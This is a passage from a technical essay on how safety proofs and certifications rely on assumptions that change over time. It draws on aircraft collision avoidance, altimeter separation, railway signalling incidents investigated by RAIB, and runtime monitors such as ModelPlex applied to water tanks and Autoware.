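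Suppose a pilot in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more while another aircraft approaches head-on at the same height. Following the ACAS X design, the proof assumes that the pilot responds within 5 s and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. If the aircraft stays level for the full 5 s and then accelerates at the minimum rate, it takes another 3.1 s to reach the advised climb speed, gaining 39 feet, and 2.4 s more to gain the remaining 61 feet. For the other aircraft to still be 500 feet away when this 100-foot climb is complete, after about 10.6 s, it must start at least 500 + 800 × 10.6 ≈ 8,950 feet away at a closing speed of 800 feet per second. If the pilot took 8 s to respond, it would have to start 2,400 feet farther away.

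Jeannin and colleagues then compared these regions with the table's advice in all 648 billion states for which it stores scores. The comparison took 480 processor cores about eight days. They counted a counterexample wherever the table's advice failed the test but other advice would have passed. They found about 15 billion when they required the first advice to be safe on its own. Many were harmless, because ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later. When they allowed for one later correction, between 32 million and 899 million remained, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

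In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. Another, 600 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, is descending towards it at 1,500 feet per minute, and they will pass in 20 seconds. If the first aircraft keeps climbing, it will pass about 560 feet above the other, but the ACAS X table advises it not to climb. If its pilot levels off at once and receives no further advice, it will pass about 30 feet below. The designers of ACAS X had independently found the same behaviour through simulation and were already correcting it in a later version.

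The proof covers all the positions and speeds in each safe region, but the comparison with the table tests only the stored points, not the interpolated advice between them. The proof also assumes that ACAS X has the exact positions of both aircraft and that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. If the oncoming aircraft in the earlier example also began to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the gap might never open.

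*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes the assumption of straight flight by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may change course, even unhelpfully. It proves that the first pilot can still avoid a near collision, provided the other aircraft's acceleration stays below a fixed limit. The limit is needed because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. This assumption is weaker than straight flight and so less likely to fail, but a new type of aircraft, such as an agile drone, could still make it false.

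The proofs use symbols for quantities like the pilot's delay, so engineers can change the numbers without redoing the proofs. Changing the shape of the manoeuvres used to take a lot of work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and presents a method that automatically derives an explicit safe region from a trajectory.

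### Reduced vertical separation

Pressure altimeters, which measure height from air pressure, become less precise as the air thins. Controllers therefore used to keep aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically above 29,000 feet. Between 1997 and 2005, regulators in the North Atlantic, Europe and North America cut this to 1,000 feet for altitudes up to 41,000 feet, which nearly doubled the number of usable levels. The smaller separation depends on aircraft flying very close to the height their instruments show.

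An altimeter error does not show up on the pilot's or the controller's display. If the altimeter reads 200 feet low, the autopilot flies 200 feet too high while the cockpit display shows the assigned altitude. The transponder reports altitude from the same altimeter, so the controller and TCAS receive the same wrong value. Monitoring agencies therefore measure height independently. Ground stations calculate an aircraft's position from the arrival times of its signals at several antennas, and analysts compare its height with weather data that give the actual height of each pressure level.

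The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, requires each airline to have the altimeter errors of at least two aircraft of each type group measured every two years or every 1,000 flight hours per aircraft, whichever is longer. The monitoring became permanent partly because measurements showed that some altimeter errors drifted after approval, although engineers had at first expected them to stay stable.

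Regional agencies also use the measurements to estimate the risk of collision. In simplified form, the number of accidents per flight hour is

N = n × P_y × P_z

where n is how often an aircraft passes another at the next level, P_y the probability that the two overlap sideways, and P_z the probability that they have lost their whole 1,000 feet of separation. ICAO's planning figures were 2.5 passings per hour and a P_z of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. If aircraft typically stray about 0.3 nautical miles from the centre of their route, P_y is about 0.058. Multiplying the three gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or one accident in 400 million flight hours, which is the target for risk from height-keeping errors.

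The formula can help identify dangerous changes that seem harmless. Satellite navigation keeps aircraft much closer to their route centrelines. If the typical deviation falls from 0.3 to 0.06 nautical miles, P_y rises about fivefold, and so does N unless n or P_z falls. Better navigation therefore made one assumption behind the vertical separation less safe. Over oceans, pilots now fly slightly to the right of the centreline to restore some of the lost randomness in their positions.

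North America's comparison of grid models every two years is similar, but in aviation the agencies can also compare their result with a fixed target. The target stays the same when traffic grows, so they can see the margin shrinking before an accident. Regional estimates of the total risk, which includes mistakes by pilots and controllers, have exceeded the overall target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ in some years, mostly because aircraft were flying at the wrong level. The agencies could then look for the cause, such as poor coordination between neighbouring control centres.

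An event with a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ is too rare to count, so analysts estimate its probability by fitting a curve to ordinary errors and extrapolating to extreme ones. The measurements only partly test the assumed shape of that curve. The method also needs a short list of quantities measurable from outside the aircraft. Height-keeping has such a list, but no comparable list covers everything a flight-control program assumes.

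### Are violated assumptions the main cause of failure?

In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) predicted that certified software would fail mainly because the assumptions under which it was built and certified were violated. Rushby reasoned that aviation's development process is very good at producing software that meets its requirements. He expected some violations to come from oversights, some from unanticipated circumstances and some from "software aging", or obsolescence.

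Rushby describes three incidents. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched wildly because its motion-sensing unit had restarted with two faulty accelerometers and the restart program allowed for only one. The same year, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe with plenty of fuel in the other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier could not send commands. The backup stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. In 1997 the displays of an Airbus A300 went blank while its pilots were recovering from a loss of control. The display system had rejected a real roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself.

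All three fit the prediction reasonably well, although Rushby attributes the A340's problem to faulty requirements. None is an example of ageing, since aircraft could already roll that fast, and two accelerometers could already fail together, when the regulators approved the designs.

Later accidents follow the same pattern. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 twice pitched down over the Indian Ocean because its flight-control software could not cope with false sensor readings that recurred 1.2 s apart. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, involved software that pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed, wrongly from the first flight, that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

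The prediction is partly true by definition, because if software meets its requirements and still causes an accident, the fault must lie in the requirements or their assumptions. The part that needs evidence is that programming errors are rare in certified software. These accidents support that claim, but not the stronger one that the world usually changes after certification.

Radio interference, rather than crashes, has exposed the clearest cases of ageing. Besides the altimeters, it has affected GPS, which many terrain-warning systems use to place the aircraft on a stored map. The designers of these systems could assume that satellite signals were genuine, but since 2023 airline crews near war zones have regularly received false ones, some of which set off warnings to pull up at cruising height. Some airlines now have crews switch off the map-based warnings in those areas, which leaves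 them with less protection against real terrain.

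## Railways: changing signalling while trains still run

A busy railway can rarely close for long enough to replace its signalling all at once. Engineers change it in stages, at night, at weekends and over Christmas, and between stages trains run on a mixture of old and new signalling. Train operators also buy vehicles that the signalling's designers never saw. Railways are among the heaviest industrial users of formal proof, so they show how well proofs hold up when the signalling or the trains change.

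### Interlocking, track circuits and train control

Points are movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. An interlocking stops signallers from setting conflicting routes over them. The first interlockings, in 1843, were mechanical. Relays (electrically operated switches) came into use from 1929 and computers from 1978 (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, 2026). Some relay interlockings are still in service.

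When a signaller requests a route, a typical interlocking works through these steps:

1. It checks that no conflicting route is in use and that the track is clear.
2. It moves the points into position and locks them.
3. It waits for detectors on the points to confirm their position.
4. It lets the signal show green.
5. It releases the points once the train has passed.

Many railways use track circuits to detect whether the track is clear. Engineers divide the rails into insulated sections, feed a small current into one end of each section and connect a relay across the rails at the other. While the section is empty, the current holds the relay up. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current bypasses the relay, which drops, and the interlocking treats the section as occupied. A flat battery or a broken wire also makes the relay drop, so these faults stop trains rather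 than endangering them. The dangerous failure occurs when a train's wheels make poor electrical contact with the rails, because the relay then stays up and the section appears empty.

The European Train Control System (ETCS) adds speed control. In what has long been called level 2, a computer called the radio block centre sends each train a movement authority, permission to travel a certain distance, along with the speed limits on the way. Equipment on the train shows the driver the current limit and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. The interlocking still sets the routes.

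### One proof for many stations

Every station has a different track layout, and proving a new program for each would be very expensive. Suppliers therefore write a generic program and configure it with site data, which list the station's routes, signals and points and the position each route needs. If d stands for the data and C for a set of rules that the data must obey, engineers can prove once that

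for every d, if C(d) holds, the program running with d is safe

For a particular station, the engineers then need to check only C(d). One of the rules might be that any two routes sharing a stretch of track appear in each other's list of conflicts. When the layout changes, the data change to d′, and the engineers check C(d′) without redoing the general proof. They must also check that d′ matches the actual track, because neither the proof nor the rules can establish this.

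The best-known proof of railway software is for line 14 of the Paris metro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. Its developers used the B method, in which programmers start from an abstract specification and refine it into code, proving at each step that the new version still satisfies the previous one. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the work took 115,000 lines of B and produced 27,800 statements to prove. Software proved more than 90% of them automatically, and people had to guide the proofs of about 2,250 (8%). The developers did no unit testing (testing of individual parts) on the safety-critical software and tested only the assembled system.

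Line 14's program and site data formed a single B project. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (2012) explains that later projects separated them so that a change in the data would not require recompiling the program. At first people checked the data by hand, and they usually needed more than six months to check 100,000 items against 200 rules. That is too slow for a station whose layout changes every few weeks during rebuilding. Engineers now use tools that test the same rules automatically.

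Many railways were slower to automate. Belgium has used a computer-based interlocking since 1992, but engineers there were still preparing its data by hand in the mid-2010s. According to *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015), the expert who wrote a station's data also tested them. In Britain, *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) presented SafeCap, a tool that proves safety properties directly from the data that signalling engineers write. At that time SafeCap supplemented manual checks, and its developers were preparing a safety case for replacing some of them.

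### The Flushing line's book of assumptions

Line 14's proof showed that the software met its specification. Between 2011 and 2013 a French company, CLEARSY, attempted a broader proof for the Flushing subway line in New York, where Thales was installing a new train control system. CLEARSY aimed to show that trains could not collide, derail on unlocked points or exceed their speed limits. The proof covered the system's design, the behaviour of trains and the procedures that drivers follow, but not the program code.

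The central property is that, at every moment, each train has a protection zone that it can stay inside using its own brakes. No two zones overlap, and none contains unlocked points. The proof tool checked that this property follows from the assumptions. But *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) describes the main product as a plain-English "book of assumptions". For each assumption, the book records who is qualified to confirm it, how to test it and an example of what would happen if it were wrong. The transit authority can recheck the list whenever the line changes.

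Some of the recorded assumptions appear below, each with a change that could make it false.

| Recorded assumption | A change that could make it false |
|---|---|
| No track circuit shows an occupied section as free | New trains whose wheels make poorer contact |
| No manually driven train is shorter than a stated minimum | A short maintenance vehicle |
| Track circuits are long enough that a car cannot stand astride one | Cars with wheels further apart |
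| Real gradients lie within the limits in the database | Track relaid at a steeper slope |
| No train appears in the middle of a section | Old points that nobody has locked |
| The interlocking clears signals only into locked zones | New site data for the interlocking |

Writing down the assumptions exposed errors before anyone had proved anything. Suppose a signaller cancels a route while a train is approaching its green signal. The signal turns red, and the interlocking waits long enough for the train to stop before unlocking the points. If the train has already passed the signal, the points stay locked. The driver loses sight of the signal slightly before reaching it, and the track circuit starts detecting the train slightly beyond it. An obvious proof misses this gap because it assumes that the driver can see the signal until the track circuit detects the train. If a train is standing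 in the gap, its driver cannot see the red light and the interlocking has not detected the train, so the points could unlock just ahead of it.

Sabatier and Burdy estimate that about half the effort went into working out the argument in ordinary language with the designers, a third into modelling and proof, and a sixth into writing and checking the book. CLEARSY later reused much of the model for another New York line with a different interlocking.

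The book makes it much easier to know what to recheck, but someone still has to connect an order for longer cars with a line in a 2013 document. A clean accident record cannot replace that check, because the safety target is less than one head-on collision per billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

### Trains that track circuits miss

Real trains can also be hard to detect, like the light railcar in the level-crossing example. Rust or a film of crushed leaves can insulate a wheel from the rail. A heavy axle tends to break through the film. Older trains also have brake blocks that press on the wheel's running surface and scrape it clean, whereas disc brakes grip a separate disc and leave the film in place. Making a train lighter and fitting better brakes can therefore make it harder to detect.

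British Rail had this problem with the Class 158, a light diesel train with disc brakes that it introduced in 1990. In autumn the trains did not always operate track circuits. As a stopgap, British Rail coupled some vehicles to older ones with brake blocks. Longer-term remedies included scrubbing blocks for the wheels and a device that induces a voltage between wheel and rail to break down the film between them. These remedies restored the assumption that trains always operate track circuits by altering the trains, which was cheaper than altering thousands of track circuits.

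Train detection can still fail. On 24 November 2019, the barriers at Norwich Road level crossing in Norfolk rose while a train was approaching. Two road vehicles crossed, and the last one was clear less than half a second before the train arrived. Contamination between the wheels and the rails had interrupted detection. The train belonged to a class introduced that summer, but leaf contamination affects older trains too, so one incident is not enough to tell how much the new design mattered.

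In North America the dispute is about how many axles a train needs. Canadian National (CN), a freight company whose tracks also carry passenger trains, has required some of those trains to have at least 32 axles so that its crossings detect them reliably. To comply, the passenger operator Amtrak has run longer trains in Illinois than its passengers needed. In October 2024 CN restricted VIA Rail's new 24-axle trains, requiring drivers to slow down at crossings until they could see that the warning equipment was working. VIA, Canada's national passenger operator, challenged the restriction in court.

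Extra axles make a train easier for a track circuit to detect because they connect the rails in parallel. If each axle connects the rails with resistance r, then N axles on the same track circuit connect them with resistance r/N. American federal rules require a track circuit to detect a connection of 0.06 ohms. A train of 24 axles is sure to meet that figure if r is below 24 × 0.06 = 1.44 ohms, and a train of 32 axles if r is below 1.92 ohms. The eight extra axles allow r to be a third higher. But if a thick film raises r to 50 ohms along the whole section, the combined resistance is far above 0.06 ohms for both trains.

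A minimum axle count is easy to enforce, but it is a proxy for the assumption that matters, that the wheels make good electrical contact with the rails. Twenty-four heavy axles with clean wheels may be easier to detect than 32 light ones with dirty wheels. CN's caution is still understandable, because detection failures lasting a few seconds usually harm nobody and so never appear in accident records. Recording how reliably each type of train activates the same crossings in the same weather would provide better evidence.

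Railways can avoid depending on current through the wheels by replacing track circuits with axle counters, which count wheels into a section and out again. However, axle counters rely on every train entering a section past a counter, an assumption that an incident in Cardiff nearly violated.

### Cardiff East: a plan for a later layout

Over Christmas 2016, Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's tracks, was completing a large resignalling project at Cardiff. On 29 December it reopened some lines for three days before closing them again for more work. The new layout did not need eight sets of points, which engineers had to fix in position until they could remove them, but they fixed only six. At 08:37, 19 minutes after sunrise, a driver leaving Cardiff Central on a green signal noticed that the points ahead were set the wrong way and stopped about three metres short of them.

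The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), Britain's independent investigator, found that the construction manager had not identified all the points that needed fixing in place, and that the project team had not made clear who should check them. The omission was harder to spot because there was no accurate drawing. According to RAIB's *Serious irregularity at Cardiff East Junction* (2017), the engineers were using a signalling plan that showed the layout as it would be by Easter 2017, with the redundant points gone. The signal box that controlled these points had closed and the track around them had changed, but the points were still there. The signaller's screen also showed the later layout, so the signaller could work out where the train had stopped only by remembering the old layout from a previous job.

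This plan showed a layout that did not exist yet, rather than one that no longer existed. Site data based on it could have passed an automatic check, because the check cannot detect a rule violation at points that are missing from the data. Network Rail's standard required an accurate plan for every stage in which trains would run, but the team had not drawn one for this stage.

An independent check on the track might have made up for the missing plan. The construction manager assumed that an email naming two sets of points was the full list for that junction. The tester in charge accepted the manager's word that the points were secure and did not look at the photographs. Managers had also cancelled two trains meant to prove the routes, because the work was running four hours late.

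If the driver had not stopped, the train would have crossed onto a neighbouring line partway along a section, without passing an axle counter. It could have gone 115 metres beyond the second set of points before the system detected it in the wrong place. Another train used that line about three minutes later. RAIB also suspected that fatigue had contributed, because staff had worked at least 250 shifts of 12 hours or more in ten days. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, closed the resulting fatigue recommendation only in February 2026, as Stewart (2026) reports in *Serious irregularity at Cardiff East Junction on 29 December 2016*.

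### Waterloo: test equipment that fell behind

At London Waterloo, engineers were extending platforms and altering the interlocking in 13 stages over two years. To test each alteration without moving real points, they built a test desk that sent the interlocking simulated signals from the track. They connected it in August 2016 through 664 wires, which stayed attached while trains ran. The desk's designers assumed the circuits it connected to would not change.

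In June 2017 other engineers on the same project changed the detection circuit for the points at the end of platform 11. These points had three pairs of movable rails, A, B and C, which had shared one circuit. After the change, A and B shared one circuit and C had another, and the test desk could simulate only the first. The desk had worked correctly when it was installed, but its design was now obsolete. The testing managers realised this shortly before the August work, but they expected only minor problems and did not warn all the testers. Nobody knew that these points were affected until 13 August, when a tester could not make the C rails respond.

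So far the fault was harmless, and the repair made it dangerous. A colleague joined the two circuits with four extra wires and left them in place when trains returned. From then on, the C rails could report the position of all three pairs. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) reconstructs what followed on the night of 14 August:

1. Testers sent the points to their other position. A and B moved, but C stayed where it was, because engineers had locked it beneath a stationary engineering train.
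2. The testers sent the points back, and A and B began to return.
3. C's detectors, through the extra wires, indicated that A and B had already arrived, so the interlocking cut the power to their motor.
4. A and B stopped halfway, unlocked, while the signaller's panel showed them in the correct position.

At 05:42 a passenger train left on a green signal and ran into the engineering train at 13 mph. Nobody was hurt.

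The project had no process for keeping the two designs consistent. In August 2016, an engineer at Network Rail asked why, and accepted an assurance that the tester in charge was managing it. Network Rail did have a procedure for coordinating overlapping designs, but it applied to separate projects, and the test desk and the interlocking belonged to the same project. The test plan required engineers to lock A and B in position. The tester in charge assumed that another team would do it, and nobody checked. *Collision at London Waterloo, 15 August 2017* (Stewart, 2022) reports that the regulator counted all three of RAIB's recommendations as implemented by March 2022.

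### The Cambrian line: a check that was not independent

The Cambrian lines in Wales have used ETCS instead of lineside signals since 2011. On 20 October 2017 a driver there reported that a temporary speed limit was missing from the display. The train had just passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. The restriction gave people at a level crossing time to see a train coming, and the higher speed cut that time from 20 seconds to 7.5. Three earlier trains had run without the restrictions that morning, and their drivers had reported nothing.

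The radio block centre kept temporary limits in memory and lost them whenever it restarted, which happened ten to twelve times a year. A second computer then sent it the limits again. That computer met a lower safety standard, so the designers had signallers compare the limits on a screen with a printed list before letting trains run.

One part of the second computer's software handled both the upload and the screen, although the designers had assumed the two were independent. That part failed on the evening of 19 October, probably because of a corrupted database. It sent no limits to the radio block centre, but the screen kept showing the limits from before the restart, so a signaller who did the check perfectly would have found nothing wrong. As RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) points out, no specification stated that the display needed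 a separate data path, so the programmers probably did not know this.

This flaw existed from the start, but the argument for the system's safety became outdated. It relied on similar equipment that the supplier was developing for a French high-speed line. Before the French system was commissioned, the supplier moved its temporary limits into memory that survives a restart, mainly so that track staff wouldn't have to confirm them after each restart. The change happened to remove the danger in France. The Welsh system kept the old memory, and its safety documents still cited the earlier French design.

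The second computer had no safety case as a product in its own right. When the independent assessor asked for evidence of a full assessment, the supplier replied that its French customer had not required a product safety case, and the assessor accepted a French review of the unfinished design instead. RAIB judged that a rigorous safety case would probably have exposed the flaw. After the incident, signalling staff began checking the limits against a separate data logger after every restart, and maintenance staff began confirming daily that trains were receiving them. RAIB also recommended that the supplier develop a technical solution that would not depend on signallers. Stewart (2024) reports in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* that the regulator closed this recommendation in March 2024.

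### Mixed versions and a new radio

European railways cannot upgrade ETCS everywhere at once, so trains and tracks with different versions have to work together. The specification gives each version a two-part number, X.Y. Older trains can run on an upgraded line only if X is unchanged. Transponders between the rails transmit the line's version number, and a train brakes if it reads an X higher than any it supports. Newer trains also support older track versions, so a railway can upgrade its trains before its lines.

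Few assumptions are checked automatically in this way, and this check covers only the interface between train and track. On the Cambrian line, the computer that failed to resend the speed limits after the restart was outside the part of ETCS that European rules standardise, so comparing version numbers would not have detected the problem.

Level 3 used to mean a system that could space trains by their exact positions instead of by fixed sections of track. Ter Beek and colleagues note that the European rules merged its main features into level 2 in 2023. An engineer who reads "level 2" in a safety case now has to check the document's date to know what the term covers.

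The radio system that ETCS uses is also changing. Level 2 trains receive their movement authorities over GSM-R, a railway version of second-generation mobile telephony, which suppliers have promised to support only until the 2030s at the latest. Its successor, the Future Railway Mobile Communication System (FRMCS), uses 5G. The usual plan is to build the new network beside the old one, fit trains with equipment for both, and switch off GSM-R on a line once every train that uses the line can run without it. For some years, a train may have to switch between the two radio systems at a border while moving, so engineers need to specify and test this temporary arrangement as carefully as the final one. Locomotives that work in several countries will probably need both radios longest, because they must keep GSM-R until the last railway on their route has replaced it.

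## Checking written assumptions while the system runs

The Flushing line's book of assumptions helps only when somebody opens it. A monitor, a program that watches the running system and raises an alarm when an assumption appears false, works even when nobody suspects a change. Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed the idea in 1995 in "Requirements monitoring in dynamic environments". They suggested inserting code into long-lived systems to check whether the systems still met their requirements, and to alert designers, maintainers and users when a system was running in an environment it wasn't designed for.

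A monitor that checks only the requirement gives poor warning. At the level crossing, it would raise its first alarm when a train reached the crossing with a vehicle still on it. Aniculăesei (2024), in *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems*, proposes monitoring the assumptions as well, which is possible only if the engineers have written them down.

### From a written assumption to an alarm

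Suppose engineers want to monitor the assumption that no train exceeds 40 m/s, using only the equipment already in place.

1. They choose signals. Nothing measures speed, but the detector reports when a train passes it, 1,200 m away, and the sensor at the crossing reports when the train has gone.
2. They translate the assumption into those signals. Between the two reports, a train of length L travels about 1,200 + L metres. If it never exceeds 40 m/s, this takes at least (1,200 + L)/40 seconds.
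3. They set a threshold. The controller does not know L, so the only safe accusation is against a train that takes less than 30 s. But a 200 m train takes less than 30 s only if it averages more than 46.7 m/s, and the crossing becomes dangerous above 44.4 m/s. If the railway supplies the train's length, the threshold for this train rises to 35 s.
4. They attach a response and a deadline. This alarm comes after the train has passed, so it cannot protect anyone on the crossing at the time. It can still tell an engineer that trains have become faster, and a deadline of a day or two might be enough.

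The railway would need a second detector, say 40 m beyond the first, to protect people from the train that sets off the alarm. A train at the 40 m/s limit covers that distance in 1 s. If timing errors can change the measured interval by 0.02 s either way, an alarm that sounds below 1.02 s catches every train above the limit, but also some that are doing only 38.5 m/s. An alarm that sounds below 0.98 s never sounds for a train that keeps to the limit, but can miss one doing 41.7 m/s. The second threshold is acceptable here because the crossing is safe up to 44.4 m/s. It would not be acceptable if longer lorries had already used up that margin.

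The response now has a much shorter deadline. Suppose the alarm applies the train's emergency brake, which slows it by 1 m/s every second. A train at 50 m/s needs 1,250 m to stop, so it will still reach the crossing. But the last vehicle will have gone by 27 s, so the train only has to arrive after that, and it will if the brakes take effect within about 9.6 s of the train passing the first detector.

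Aniculăesei gives an example in which braking one step later leads to a collision. A robot moves along a three-lane corridor, and its design assumes that no obstacle moves faster than 2 units per step. An oncoming obstacle in the next lane speeds up to 3. If the robot starts braking at once, it stops two units short of a second obstacle, which has also sped up and is approaching in the robot's lane. If the robot waits one step, until the second obstacle is within the calculated collision distance, the robot is still moving when they are one unit apart, which the model counts as a collision. Aniculăesei constructed the example as an illustration, so it shows that an early alarm can help but not how often.

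The example also leaves unclear when an alarm should end. Aniculăesei defines the monitor as comparing the limit with the highest speed seen so far. That speed can never fall, so the alarm would be permanent, but in the worked sequences it clears once the fast obstacles have passed. A robot needs the alarm to clear so that it can move again, while an engineer who wants to know whether the assumption still holds needs a permanent record.

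### What the equipment at the crossing cannot show

The assumption that the sensors report every train is harder to monitor, because a missed train and an empty line both produce no report. The sensor at the crossing offers a partial check. If it reports a train that the detector did not report, the detector must have missed it. But if both sensors respond to weight, the light railcar will set off neither.

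A monitor must give the same verdict in two situations that produce exactly the same signals. If the assumption is true in one and false in the other, one of those verdicts is wrong, and no improvement in the software can fix that. The railway needs a signal from another source, such as satellite positions sent by the trains or the signallers' list of trains that ran.

The equipment does not observe road vehicles. A camera could time each one from when it enters the crossing to when it leaves, whether or not a train is coming. A lorry that takes 17 s, with no train for an hour, would show that the 15 s assumption is false. The camera would also reveal the queue from the new traffic signal, because a car caught in it takes too long to clear. The monitor does not need a term for the queue as long as it measures how long vehicles take to clear the crossing.

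| Assumption | With the equipment in place | Useful extra signal | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No train exceeds 40 m/s | A rough check after the train has passed | Train lengths, or a second detector | A train that accelerates after the second detector |
| The sensors report every train | Only misses by one sensor and not the other | Train positions from an independent source | A maintenance vehicle that sends no position |
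| Vehicles clear within 15 s | No check | A camera or radar | A slower vehicle that has not yet used the road |

### What no finite record can settle

The clearing-time assumption covers every vehicle that will ever use the crossing, so observing vehicles that clear in time cannot confirm it. A single slow lorry could still refute it later. If a monitor has never raised an alarm, this shows only that its signals have not yet contradicted the assumption.

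By contrast, a finite record can confirm a claim that something will eventually happen but cannot refute it, which is also why counting errors failed for such guarantees. Seeing the barriers rise after this morning's train confirms that they eventually would, but if they are still down, they may yet rise. If the claim covers every train, a finite record cannot confirm it either, because there may always be another train.

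Engineers usually deal with this by adding a deadline, for example that the barriers rise within 60 s of the train leaving. A record can refute the claim with a deadline, but that claim is stronger than the original and may be false when the original is true. Claims about probabilities, such as that one train in ten runs at top speed, need statistical tests, because almost any finite record is possible under almost any probability.

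### Deriving the checks from a proof

Monitors written one at a time may omit something the proof relies on. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead uses a theorem prover to derive the conditions from the model used in the proof. In its running example, a controller reads the water level x in a tank with maximum level m and sets the flow f, which can fill or drain the tank by at most 1 litre per second. The controller makes a new decision at least once every ε seconds. The model allows any flow that cannot overfill the tank before the next decision, so f must not exceed (m − x)/ε. The proof shows that the level then stays between 0 and m.

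Checking that the level is between 0 and m would detect an overflow only after it had happened. ModelPlex instead takes two successive readings and checks whether the model could have produced the second from the first. If x⁺ is the new level and t the time since the controller's decision, the conditions are:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + f × t

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

The prover also shows that any two readings that meet these conditions fit the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes the remaining step as finishing a proof at run time. The software substitutes measured values for the variables, and if the conditions hold, the model's safety proof also covers the new state.

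Mitsch and Platzer derive separate monitors for commands and for their results. A controller monitor uses the first condition to check each command before it reaches the valves. A model monitor checks all the conditions, so it also detects when the water does not behave as predicted. A prediction monitor checks whether the water level could become unsafe before the next decision if the physics departed from the model by up to a fixed amount.

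In their simulation, the controller ran every 2 s. At 4 s it chose too large an inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one that drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 s, water entered slightly faster than the controller had commanded. The model monitor detected this at 14 s, one control cycle after it began. The controller monitor could not have detected it. The checks require little computation. The controller monitor for a model of the European Train Control System has only 153 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators.

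Mitsch and Platzer advise revising the model if the model monitor is often violated, so the monitor can help detect when the model is out of date. But real water never obeys the equation exactly, so the monitor must allow some slack, and a permanent change smaller than the slack will never raise an alarm. The monitor also compares only the quantities in the model, and it can be no better than the sensors that measure them.

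*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to sensors with bounded errors and to actuators that do not carry out commands exactly. When the variable that matters cannot be measured, the monitor has to infer it from how other variables change. At the crossing, for instance, no sensor measures wear in a barrier motor, but the closing time gives some indication of it.

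### Monitoring Autoware

Autoware is open-source driving software used in research and on real roads. Its controller turns a planned path of waypoints into steering and acceleration. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) applied the ModelPlex approach to this controller by hand. The control code was too complicated to prove correct directly, so Ishii used a simpler model in which the controller may choose any curvature and acceleration within certain constraints.

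Ishii proved in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used for ACAS X, that the model vehicle stays close to an arc leading to its target waypoint and has the right speed if it arrives. A further proof shows that some sequence of control choices will get it there. The monitor checked whether Autoware's own choices satisfied the constraints.

Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in each of two simulators, a lightweight one and AWSIM, which uses a physics engine. A script divided the logs into at least 1,972 overlapping stretches per simulator, each ending when the vehicle reached or passed its target waypoint. The results below allow an error of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

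| Outcome | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Constraints met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Constraints met, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Constraints broken, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Constraints broken, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

At every tolerance Ishii tried, the vehicle reached its target on every stretch that met all the constraints. This is useful evidence because the proof shows only that some control choices would reach the target, not that Autoware's would. Broken constraints were also a fairly good warning, since the vehicle then missed its target in 84% of cases in the lightweight simulator and 90% in AWSIM. The share of stretches that met the constraints and reached the target depended heavily on the tolerance, however, and fell to 63.9% and 43.7% respectively when Ishii reduced the position tolerance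 to 0.05 m.

Some of the agreement comes from how Ishii set up the test. Ishii widened the acceleration limits to 1.5 m/s² to cover most of the outliers in the logs, and excluded stretches that ended too early to judge. Seven tasks in one simulator and 19 in the other produced no logs because planning or control failed. The script ran after the drives, so it never had to intervene.

Nothing in the simulated city changed either, so the study shows how well a model fits a program, not whether a monitor would notice a change in the world. The closest it comes to testing that is a switch to a more detailed simulator, with the same software and constraints, where the share of stretches that broke a constraint rose from 6.8% to 11.5%. A real car might fit the model even less well.

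### Comparing operating data with the safety case

Some assumptions concern rates, and a single event provides little evidence about a rate. A safety case, the written argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may include the claim that a detector misses no more than one train in 100,000. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) proposes recording such thresholds in safety contracts and comparing them with data from operation. Jaradat and Iain Bate derived thresholds from fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine. They calculated how far one failure rate could rise before the whole system missed its target.

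Such a contract links a number to the part of the argument that depends on it, so engineers know which claims to re-examine when the number is wrong. Without the link, a maintenance team might record a worsening failure rate for years without learning that a safety argument relied on the old one.

The comparison needs a lot of data. Forty trains a day use the crossing, or 14,600 a year. If the detector missed trains at three times the permitted rate, it would still have about a 64% chance of going a whole year without a miss. A railway could pool data from 200 similar crossings, where it would expect about 29 misses a year at the permitted rate and 88 at three times that rate. But pooling could hide one very bad crossing among many good ones, and the railway would still need an independent signal to count the misses.

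### The fallback and its own assumptions

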